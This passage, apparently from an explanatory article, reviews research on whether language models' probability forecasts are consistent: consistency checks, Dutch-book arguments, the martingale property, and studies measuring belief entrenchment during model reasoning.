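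GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule, where it barely improved. Fluri and colleagues suggested that complicated checks might therefore keep exposing mistakes after models learn to pass simple ones. But GPT-4's high failure rate on Bayes' rule is partly due to a stricter threshold. The violation is the square root of the difference between P(A)P(B|A) and P(B)P(A|B), so a small difference gets a high score. Suppose a model gives A and B a 50% chance each, B given A 50%, and A given B 60%. The products are 0.25 and 0.30, so the violation is 0.22, which counts as strong. An error of the same ten percentage points on a negation pair scores only 0.1.

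The monotonicity score has a different weakness. It depends only on the order of the forecasts. A model that puts five future world records in exactly the wrong order gets the maximum violation of 1, whether its forecasts differ by a hundredth of a second or by a whole second. Problems like this led Paleka and colleagues to replace these measures with one based on guaranteed profit.

The same study found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image. It also found that GPT-3.5-turbo switched from denying bail to granting it in 78 of 1,560 cases when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

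### Random error and systematic bias

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so some contradictions could be due to chance. A setting called the temperature controls the randomness: at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at 1 it samples words with the probabilities it learned in training. Fluri and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for the results above, but OpenAI's models still varied slightly. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated the paraphrase test on GPT-3.5-turbo with four copies of the same question instead of four different wordings. Only 6% of the sets had a strong violation, compared with 30.8% for the paraphrases, so chance explains at most about a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases.

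Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, separated chance from bias with a method that psychologists had developed for people. They combined a model's answers into expressions that have to equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

Random errors that raise an answer as often as they lower it cancel out over many questions, so the expression averages zero. An average that stays away from zero is therefore evidence of bias.

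The study used 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (rainy and cold, for instance), and half concerned politics, the economy and technology. Results from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 all deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's do. The deviation depended on how many more probabilities an expression added than it subtracted. On this pattern, expressions that add and subtract equal numbers of probabilities, like the one above, should stay near zero, while those that add more than they subtract should come out higher.

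A pull towards 50% would explain this. Suppose a forecaster's underlying probabilities are 30% for A, 20% for B without A, and 50% for at least one of A and B. These are consistent, because 30% and 20% add up to 50%. Now suppose each answer it gives is four fifths of the underlying probability plus 10 percentage points. Its answers are then 34%, 26% and 50%, and the first two add up to 60%. The sum includes the extra 10 points twice, while the third answer includes them only once, which leaves a gap of 10 points.

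The same biased forecaster would pass the AndOr check, which uses the expression with two additions and two subtractions, because the extra points cancel out. It would also pass the Negation check, because 30% and 70% become 34% and 66%, which still add up to 100%. Of the ten checks in the previous section, only the But check matches the three-term example, and it would catch the bias.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pull with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. In this account, a person imagines the situation a few times, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation that favours moderate probabilities. If θ is the underlying probability, N the number of imagined cases and β the strength of the prior, the average answer is

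(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this gives the forecaster in the example. A rival account attributes the pull to random errors in the imagined cases, and the language models' answers do not show which account is correct. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they think training a model to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference, but they present this as a conjecture.

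They also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. The larger models varied less and had smaller biases than the smaller ones, though no model was fully consistent.

### Ten checks on forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues ran the ten checks on a much larger and more realistic set of questions. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write 2,621 more from news articles. Some of the generated questions were variations of others. For example, a question about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane harvest became one about Turkey's wheat and hazelnuts. GPT-4o wrote another 900 questions about events up to 2028.

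Most of the checks combine two or three events. Combining questions at random would produce unrelated pairs, such as the value of SpaceX given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka, so the researchers had a language model rate the possible combinations for relevance and kept the best ones.

The team tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most of them answered 500 sets of questions for each check. A model failed a set if a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 from its answers. The table gives the share of sets that o1-mini failed and the share that GPT-4o failed on the questions about 2028.

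| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions about 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

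Many of these failures were large. On the platform questions, o1-mini's average violation of Negation was 0.07, which is what a forecaster would score by giving an event a 63% chance and its negation 63% as well. (The average weights large contradictions heavily, so the typical pair was closer to consistent than this.)

The Consequence and And checks had the lowest failure rates, probably because they are inequalities. If a model gives A a 30% chance and B must happen whenever A does, any forecast for B from 30% to 100% passes, whereas a paraphrase of A has to get almost the same number. The Or check is also an inequality, but o1-mini failed it twice as often as And. The rates also depend on the source of the questions, with o1-mini failing the Cond check on 41% of the platform sets and 66% of the news sets.

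The team did not measure how much each model's answers vary from run to run, so we can't tell how many of these failures are due to chance. Explaining them all by chance would require a lot of randomness. For forecasts near 50%, a pair fails Negation when its two probabilities add up to about 10 points or more above or below 100%. For independent random errors alone to make 58% of pairs fail, the error in each answer would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

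The failure rates of o1-mini on Negation and Paraphrase are within two points of each other on both sets of questions, so its answers seem to have shifted about as much when the wording changed as when the question was reversed. If the model had trouble with the word "not", it should have done worse on Negation. GPT-4o did do worse on Negation than on Paraphrase in the 2028 questions, 49% against 37%, so reversing the question may have caused it some additional trouble.

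### Dutch books on stock returns

For their questions about stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, but not the company's name.

Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered a question about each event in a separate session.

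The study includes 15 models: five Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six open-weight models. One of the 15, GPT-OSS-120B, gave 345,500 of the 365,100 answers. OpenAI released it on August 5, 2025, just before the first trading day in the sample. The release date matters for consistency as well as accuracy, because a model that had memorized the returns could answer every question with 0% or 100% and never contradict itself.

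The mean profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021 per unit stake, so on average at least one of its probabilities had to change by about 0.2 percentage points to make the set consistent. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. These contradictions are small compared with forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, which only just fail the test of Paleka and colleagues and allow a profit of 0.05 per unit stake. However, the mean is about 40 times larger than rounding could produce.

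At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. By this measure, it was not much more consistent than a forecaster that ignored the questions and answered 50% to all 14, which would score 0.25. Such a forecaster would give the four ranges a total probability of 200%, so a trader who sold a quarter of a ticket on each range would collect 0.50 and pay out 0.25.

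The difference in mean profit was also statistically distinguishable from zero for 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of the 15 models, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it partly because it looked consistent in early trials on other data. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may reflect how long the models reasoned as well as how good they are. Andrews and Sarkar also tested only one kind of question, and they acknowledge that asking differently might change the ranking.

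For the same reason, the low score of GPT-OSS-120B doesn't mean that models have solved the problems that o1-mini had in 2024. The 60 past returns give every session the same obvious starting point, which is how often the stock's return fell in each range, while a question about an election or a new technology comes without such data.

### Joint events and longer horizons

Andrews and Sarkar next asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. The prompt showed both stocks' returns, and the questions covered the 14 events for each stock plus 16 joint events, one for each combination of ranges. The joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

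The larger number of questions may explain part of this increase, but the linked and dispersed sets in the previous section differed in the same direction even though they had the same number of questions. The model was also less consistent about one stock's 14 events when the prompt showed a second stock, although the questions about the first stock had not changed.

The researchers also extended the forecasts to as many as four days ahead and added questions about joint events, such as the return being positive on both of the first two days. At each horizon, these joint questions similarly made the forecasts less consistent than questions about each day alone.

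Comparing one horizon with another is harder because the prompt included the number of days the exercise covered, which affected even the model's forecasts for the next day. Those forecasts were significantly more consistent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two, for no obvious reason.

They also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 or 10 years in the future, to show that the method works when no outcome is available. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the next-day figure. The differences between these three figures are within the margin of error, although one might expect the ten-year forecasts to be worse than the two-year ones if distance itself made forecasts inconsistent. The long-range prompts also contained a complicated condition, that the stock must still be listed on that day, which may account for some of the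 increase over the next-day figure.

### How much depends on the prompt?

For the remaining experiments, Andrews and Sarkar went back to one stock and one day and varied the prompt while keeping the same 14 events.

Adding a table of how often the past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more consistent. But telling the model to count these frequencies itself, use them as starting estimates and then apply its judgment made the forecasts much less consistent. This is probably because the model recounted 60 numbers in every session and did not always get the same result.

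Naming the company caused a small but significant increase in inconsistency, and adding a news headline about it caused a large one. A headline may well justify changing a forecast, but the same headline appeared in all 14 sessions, so a consistent forecaster would have changed all its answers and kept them compatible with each other.

Putting an event and its complement in the same prompt made the forecasts more consistent, but putting two less closely related events together made them less consistent. When all 14 events were in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero, about as low as rounding allows.

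Fluri and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023 by telling the models to work out the opposite question and consider both before answering. GPT-4's strong violations of Negation fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. On the other checks, strong violations rose slightly, from 13 to 18 of the 104 paraphrase sets and from 30 to 35 of the 51 Bayes' rule sets. These increases could be due to chance, but the instruction didn't make GPT-4 more consistent in general.

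Andrews and Sarkar also inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast. In one, the person mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another, that their phone battery was at 70%. In others, the person expressed fear or optimism, or reported having 10% of their savings in the company. At least six of the seven notes significantly increased the inconsistency, and the worst increased it about tenfold. The optimistic note had one of the two largest effects. The other came from a note in which the person claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

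The gut feeling could have made the forecasts so much less consistent because the same note appeared with every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose the model moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. A forecast of 30% for an event becomes 34%, while the forecast of 70% for its complement stays the same, so the two total 104%. That pair allows a profit of 0.02 per unit stake, about ten times the mean in the basic test. Optimism could have a similar effect if it makes the model more likely to expect whatever event the question describes.

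Andrews and Sarkar point out that most of the notes should lead to forecasts that are consistent with each other, even if some of the notes contain information. Some might, because a person may have good reasons to be optimistic about a stock.

### What does a violation show?

Contradictory answers are a problem for anyone who combines them, whatever the cause. For example, one department of an insurance company might ask a model for the chance of a flood while another asks for the chance of no flood, and the two answers might add up to 120%. To find out what is wrong with the model, however, someone has to know where the contradiction came from. One possible cause is that the model answered the questions in separate sessions and so couldn't check one answer against the other.

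Random variation is the easiest cause to test for, because one can repeat the questions. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 40% or 60%, both for an event and for its negation. Half of its pairs of answers will add up to 80% or 120% instead of 100%, but the averages will be 50% and 50%, which is consistent. Averaging should therefore remove most of the inconsistency if it is random. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B, consistency improved only modestly. Since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, chance could explain little of the inconsistency.

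Fluri and colleagues argue that even random contradictions should count against a model in high-stakes uses, because randomness does not make an unreliable answer any better. This is reasonable if the user will ask only once, but less convincing if the user can average twenty answers. Averaging multiplies the cost, however, and may not help much, as with GPT-OSS-120B.

A model can also misread a question. When Fluri and colleagues read GPT-3.5-turbo's worst answers on Negation, they found that it had often overlooked the word "not", or had interpreted the question correctly but ended by giving the probability of the opposite event. If a model gives an event a 10% chance and also answers 10% for its negation, the sum falls 80 points short of 100%. The same mistake has no effect when the model's probability for the event is 50%. Many large violations at extreme probabilities therefore suggest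 misreading rather than inconsistent underlying forecasts. GPT-4 handled these negations correctly.

Some of these contradictions come from flawed questions. One example paraphrase set from Fluri and colleagues asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. One rewording asks about "casualties" instead, which normally include the wounded, so a careful forecaster should give it a higher probability. Paleka and colleagues used language models to write and check thousands of questions, and one of their examples has a similar flaw. Its title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but under its detailed rules a landing up to the end of 2030 counts. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of o1-mini's failures come from such questions. The stock-return questions don't have this problem, so the contradictions found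 there are better evidence about the model, though they are smaller.

Even after these causes are ruled out, a violation doesn't prove that the model lacks a coherent picture of the world from which it derives its answers, though it may lack one. The forecaster in the Bayesian Sampler has perfectly consistent underlying probabilities and contradicts itself only because it distorts them when it reports them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point using cognitive science's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour that a test observes. A model that breaks the rules of probability may be able to follow them but fail because of how the question is phrased or how the model is tested.

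GPT-OSS-120B clearly had some such ability, because its forecasts were almost perfectly consistent when it saw all 14 events together. But this doesn't show that it had a stable opinion about the stock. In one session, it could produce 14 consistent answers by choosing a probability for each of the four ranges and adding them up to get the other ten. In separate sessions, it would have had to choose the same four probabilities every time, but a remark about somebody's phone battery was enough to change its answers.

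## What does a predictable change of forecast show?

The checks described so far compare answers that a model gives at one moment. A test over time compares its answers to the same question before and after it learns something or thinks further. By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict whether the later answers will be higher or lower on average. A trader who can predict this can make money, but what that shows about the forecaster depends on what the trader had to know.

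### A Dutch book over two dates

The earlier bankruptcy example contained a Dutch book over two dates. The forecaster stated consistent probabilities of 30% overall, 50% after bad accounts and 10% after good ones, but its forecast would actually have moved to 20% after good accounts. A trader who knew the forecaster's later price in both cases could make a sure profit.

The trader only needs to know how the forecaster will respond to good accounts. The trader can then buy a conditional ticket today for 0.10, which pays 1 if the company goes bankrupt, but the forecaster refunds the price if the accounts are bad. If the accounts are good, the trader sells the ticket back for 0.20 and makes 0.10; otherwise the trader makes nothing. To profit in both cases, the trader also sells a tenth of a ticket on the accounts being good. This brings in 0.05 and costs 0.10 if they are good, so the total profit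 is 0.05 either way.

The philosopher David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It works whenever a forecaster's new probability will differ from its old conditional probability. If the new one will be lower, the trader reverses the bets. The sure profit is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the probability of the evidence. A forecaster can avoid such losses only by *conditioning*, which means adopting its old conditional probability given whatever it has learned. This works because all its present and future prices then come from a single probability distribution.

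The argument assumes that the trader knows the forecaster's update rule in advance. A trader who knew only that the forecaster would move to either 20% or 0% after good accounts wouldn't know whether to buy or sell. We rarely know a person's update rule this well. A language model's rule is easier to learn, because a researcher can show the same model good accounts in one session and bad accounts in another, and record both forecasts before the real accounts appear.

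Even a sure profit doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Perhaps 20% is the right forecast after good accounts, and the earlier forecast of 10% was the mistake.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can look for such mistakes by making three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Forecasts needed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional and unconditional forecasts | All from one date | 30% overall, but 50% given bad accounts and 20% given good ones, which are equally likely |
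| A forecast and a later forecast | Two dates, many questions | Forecasts of 70% rise to 80% on average |
| One change and the next change | Three dates, many questions | A rise is usually followed by another rise |

A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail another. The forecaster in the bankruptcy example passes Paleka and colleagues' ExpEvidence check, which compares conditional and unconditional forecasts, because its stated probabilities are consistent with each other, even though it doesn't act on them.

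A forecaster might overreact to headlines and correct itself a day later. Its forecast goes from 50% to 70% and then to 60% after good news, and from 50% to 30% and then to 40% after bad news, which is equally likely. The second change always reverses half of the first, so a trader who saw the first could predict the second. Comparing only the first and last forecasts would miss this, because the average change between them is zero.

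### Turning the comparisons into statistics

The trader in the Lewis–Teller argument is certain to profit. Comparisons across many questions instead test for a pattern that would make a trader money on average. We can think of each statistic as a trading strategy that uses the forecasts so far to set how many tickets to buy.

To test whether one change predicts the next, the trader buys after a rise and sells after a fall. Economists have used this test since Nordhaus defined *weakly efficient* forecasts in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) as those whose revisions and errors are both uncorrelated with past revisions. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests the correlation between revisions was positive. Forecasters can produce this pattern by responding to news too slowly. If news justifies raising an oil price forecast from $60 to $70,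 a cautious forecaster may raise it to $65 this month and $70 the next, so the first revision predicts the second.

The part of the test about revisions doesn't need outcomes, unlike the part about errors, but both need repeated forecasts of the same event. For example, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on UK inflation, uses about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven dates. A single event gives few revisions, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pools revisions across events to make the test more powerful.

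The comparison of a forecast with a later one needs only two forecasts per question. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line,

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error,

and use the slope M as their measure. It is zero if the martingale property holds. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call *belief entrenchment*.

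Suppose a model gives equal numbers of 20%, 50% and 80% forecasts, which later move to 14%, 50% and 86% on average. Each forecast moves further from 50% by a fifth of its original distance, so the slope M is 0.2. A trader could buy 0.3 tickets on each 80% forecast and sell 0.3 on each 20% forecast, where 0.3 is the forecast's distance from the average forecast. This makes an average of 0.018 on each of these questions and nothing on the 50% forecasts, or 0.012 per question overall. Dividing 0.012 by the variance of the earlier forecasts, 0.06, also gives 0.2. In general, M equals the average profit of this strategy divided by that variance.

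The slope does not measure the constant, which the martingale property also requires to be zero. A model that raises every forecast by five points has a slope of zero, but a trader could still profit by buying everything.

### How much should a forecast move?

The martingale property also limits the size of changes. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures the uncertainty in a probability p by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and measures movement by the square of each change. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

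To see why, let p be the present probability and p′ the later one. Since the average of p′ is p,

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′).

For example, a forecast of 30% that is equally likely to move to 50% or 10% has a movement of 0.2² = 0.04 in both cases. Its uncertainty starts at 0.21 and becomes either 0.25 or 0.09. The average of those is 0.17, so the expected reduction is also 0.04.

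If the question resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement must equal the first forecast's uncertainty, p(1 − p). In the 2019 working version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so its uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16.

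A forecaster with more movement than this changes its forecasts more than the information it receives justifies. If a question starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, and the chance that total movement exceeds 5 is less than 5%, because otherwise the average would be above 0.25. It takes about twenty swings between 25% and 75% to reach a total of 5, though Augenblick and Rabin lower the cut-off to 2.69 with a finer argument. No similar test exists for a single series of very small changes. A steady decline may be proper, as with the strike forecast described earlier, so it would take many such series to show a problem.

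Movement minus uncertainty reduction, called *excess movement*, also corresponds to a trading strategy. For a single change, it has the same average as (2p − 1)(p − p′), the profit of a trader who sells 2p − 1 tickets at the first price and buys them back at the second. When p is below 50%, 2p − 1 is negative, so the trader buys first and sells later. In both cases, the trader is betting that forecasts will return towards 50%. If the earlier forecasts average 50%, average excess movement is −2 times the slope M times their variance, so the two tests measure the same thing with opposite signs.

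It may seem odd that overreacting to evidence should bring forecasts back towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, and is about to read a report that points the right way 70% of the time, whether or not the bill passes. There is a 62% chance that the report will favour passage. The forecaster's average later forecast depends on how reliable it believes the report to be:

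| Believed reliability | Forecast after a favourable report | Forecast after an unfavourable report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 90% | 63% | 80% |
| 90% (overreaction) | 97% | 31% | 72% |
| 60% (underreaction) | 86% | 73% | 81% |

A forecast of 80% can rise by at most 20 points but fall by as many as 80, so exaggerating changes in both directions lowers the average new forecast. Underreaction has the opposite effect and produces a positive slope. Augenblick and Rabin show that confirmation bias, which they model as giving too much weight to one's prior belief, can have the same effect as underreaction. We therefore can't tell from a positive slope alone whether a model gives too much weight to its prior belief or too little to new evidence.

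In real data, Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events showed 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Forecasts from an algorithm that updated after each play of a baseball game moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed nearly equal movement and uncertainty reduction once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

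An average near zero can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) concerns people who react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. These errors can cancel out, so the paper proposes testing whether excess movement varies with the strength of the evidence.

### Bad updating or wrong expectations?

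All these statistics average over what actually happened, but the martingale property concerns what the forecaster expected to happen. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives an example in which the two differ greatly. A large group of people all give an event a 50% chance. Each then receives private information. A quarter of them move to 80%, and the rest become certain that the event will happen. Nobody's probability has fallen, and the average has risen to 95%.

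Surprisingly, everyone in the group may have followed Bayes' rule. Suppose that beforehand they all expected one of three kinds of news:

| News | Probability they gave it | Forecast afterwards | Share who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31.25% | 80% | 25% |
| Conclusive | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Rules the event out | 43.75% | 0% | 0% |

The later forecasts, weighted by the probabilities the forecasters gave to the news, average 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, as the martingale property requires. The forecasters updated correctly but were wrong about which news would arrive.

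Molavi proves that if the question has finitely many answers and the prior rules none of them out, then for any later beliefs, some set of expectations about the news makes them compatible with Bayes' rule. The average later belief has to equal the prior only if the reasoner's beliefs about the probability of each kind of news are correct. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but the 2024 version of Molavi's paper shows that this holds only when the reasoner's expectations about the news are correct.

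A predictable change across real questions therefore doesn't require a self-contradiction. A trader could have made money from Molavi's group by buying at 0.50, but only by knowing more about the coming news than the group did. Wrong expectations about the news are still a fault for anyone who relies on the forecasts, but a different fault from failing to update on the news.

A researcher can separate these faults by first asking the forecaster for the probability of each kind of news and for its forecast given that news. If its later forecast differs from the one it gave for the news that arrived, wrong expectations about the news cannot explain the difference. This method again requires asking for conditional probabilities, and models may misinterpret those questions.

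A forecaster with correct expectations can still look biased in a small sample. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, such a forecaster would have had to lower, at about the same time, its forecasts that hundreds of conferences, concerts and sporting events would go ahead. Treating these changes as independent would make a single surprise look like overwhelming evidence of bias.

### A timid first guess

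The same regression can compare a model's belief at the start of its reasoning with its belief at the end, even if no news arrives in between. A positive slope may mean that the model used its reasoning to find support for its first answer. It may also mean that the first answer was too close to 50% and the reasoning rightly corrected it.

Suppose a model first answers 70% to half the questions and 30% to the rest, and after reasoning changes these to 80% and 20%. The slope is 0.5. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be true, the reasoning improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. If 70% and 30% turn out to be true instead, it worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.22. The forecasts and the slope are the same in both cases, so we need the outcomes to know whether the reasoning helped.

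He and colleagues acknowledge that in a single case, it is hard to tell a justified move towards the prior opinion from a biased one. They therefore measure many cases, but if all the first guesses are too close to 50%, adding more cases only measures that error more precisely. Models might well make such guesses, given the pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths found. If reasoning only removed the distortion in the earlier example, where each answer kept four fifths of its distance from 50%, the slope would be 0.25.

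One could reply that a good reasoner should correct for its own underconfidence. If it knows that its answers of 70% usually become 80% after more thought, it should say 80% immediately. The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues does this in the limit, where its current expectations match its predictions of its later ones. If its current prices were repeatedly lower than those predictions, a trader could keep buying now and selling later, and its winnings would grow without bound, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

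Such a reasoner also comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it assumes that its later probability for a statement will be above 70%, it already gives that statement a probability of at least 70%. Its probabilities may still change a lot. Suppose it gives each of many distant digits of π a 10% chance of being a 7. Calculating the digits will eventually raise about a tenth of those probabilities to nearly 100% and lower the others to nearly zero, so the average change will be about zero.

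Limited time to think therefore can't justify predictable changes indefinitely. However, we can't use a guarantee that holds only in the limit to determine how good a language model's first guess should be.

### Noise in the measured belief

To measure how a model's belief changes as it reasons, He et al. use a second language model, the judge, which reads the reasoning and assigns a probability to the belief expressed at each stage. Any random error in the judge's first rating makes the belief seem to move in the opposite direction afterwards. If the judge rates a 60% belief at 65% and then rates it correctly at the next stage, an unchanged belief appears to have fallen by five points.

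Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, calculate the effect on the slope. If the true beliefs have variance Var and the independent errors have variance σ², a perfect updater appears to have a slope of

−σ² / (Var + σ²).

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025/0.065, or about −0.038. Noise also adds 2σ² to the excess movement at each step, which is 0.005 here. Both effects make a perfect updater appear to overreact.

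The same noise can hide entrenchment. With these numbers, a model with a true slope of 0.05 would appear to have a slope of about 0.01. Independent errors therefore can't easily explain a clearly positive slope, but they may be the only cause of a slightly negative one.

To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues use an even earlier reading of the belief. They divide the covariance between this earlier reading and the change by the covariance between the earlier reading and the prior. They assume that errors in separate readings are independent, so the errors cancel out on average. In a simulation of a perfect updater with noisy readings, the usual slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction requires at least three readings per question, so it doesn't work for a study that recorded only the first and last beliefs.

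Researchers shouldn't always remove noise, however. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that very large random errors may be better seen as a failure of the forecaster than as a nuisance. For language models, the source of the noise matters. If a model's forecast moves from 40% on Monday to 60% on Tuesday without any news, a trader can buy at the first price and sell at the second. That trade isn't possible if the model gave 50% both times and the judge misread its answers as 40% and 60%.

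### Passing without forecasting well

A forecaster can have unpredictable revisions and still make large errors. Mankiw and Shapiro, in *News or Noise?*, found that revisions to early estimates of US gross national product were unpredictable, and concluded that the estimates made efficient use of the available information. But that information was not enough for a precise estimate. If an early estimate showed no growth in the latest quarter, the 80% confidence interval for the final figure ran from −2.8% to +2.8%.

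A forecaster that ignores all information can also pass. If it always answers 50%, there are no changes to predict, and its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. The same is true if it always answers 90%, however few of the events happen.

Adding the outcome as a final forecast of 0% or 100% exposes some of these forecasters. One that always says 90% has an initial uncertainty of 0.09, so its expected movement at resolution should also be 0.09. The average movement is 0.09 if 90% of the events occur, but if only 60% occur, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The forecaster that always says 50% still passes, because its movement at resolution is 0.25 whatever the outcome, which equals its initial uncertainty.

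## Do models' beliefs move predictably while they reason?

When a model reasons in writing before answering, it gets no new information from outside. By the martingale property, its initial belief therefore shouldn't predict which way the reasoning will move it. He et al. (2025) tested this on six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They found that beliefs usually moved further in the direction they already leaned, though it is less clear whose beliefs they measured.

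### The Martingale Score experiments

The models answered three kinds of questions. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For the third kind, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and acted as the chair who decides whether a machine learning conference should accept it.

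The models reasoned either by *chain of thought*, working through the question step by step with a blank line between steps, or by *debate*, arguing against a copy of themselves that took the opposite position. The researchers also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to everything the model writes. A "critical-thinking" prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong. A "prior-conforming" prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief and not to hint at the opposite view. The other runs had no system prompt. Six models, three prompt conditions and three kinds of questions make 54 setups for chain of thought and another 54 for debate, each with more than 100 questions.

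Models' stated confidence is often unreliable, so He and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to give a probability after each reasoning step. The published Martingale Scores are slopes per step.

For chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives:

| Questions | No system prompt | Critical-thinking prompt | Prior-conforming prompt |
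|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

He and colleagues report mean scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper acceptance. The last figure looks too high, because the 18 scores for paper acceptance average 0.057. Ignoring the minus signs on the three negative scores, all from the prior-conforming prompt, gives 0.086.

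### How large is the effect?

A slope that looks negligible per step can compound over a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek V3, for example, had a slope of 0.0335 on forecasting questions without a system prompt. If the average belief stays the same, each step multiplies a belief's distance from that average by 1.0335. Over ten steps, the distance grows by about 39% (1.0335¹⁰ ≈ 1.39). With an average of 50%, a belief of 70% would rise to about 78%, and a belief of 30% would fall to about 22%.

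Most of the reasoning was probably shorter than that. The largest comparison between judges had about 6.5 recorded beliefs per problem, which corresponds to five or six steps and growth of about 20%.

The slope also can't stay constant for long. At 0.103, the mean for r/ChangeMyView, ten steps would multiply a belief's distance from 50% by 2.7, moving a belief of 70% to 103%. Either the slope shrinks as beliefs approach 0% or 100%, or the reasoning ends before they reach those limits.

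### Debate, prompts and models

On forecasting questions, debate produced 6 positive and 12 negative scores, none significant. This may be because the text of a debate argues both sides. However, the debate scores were also less precise. DeepSeek R1's score of 0.056 in debate without a system prompt was higher than any of its chain-of-thought scores on forecasting, but only the chain-of-thought scores were significant.

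He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all the setups that debate reduces entrenchment. The scores for paper acceptance point the other way, since all 18 debate scores were positive and averaged 0.143. (A step in a debate may contain more argument than a step in a chain of thought, so the sizes are hard to compare.)

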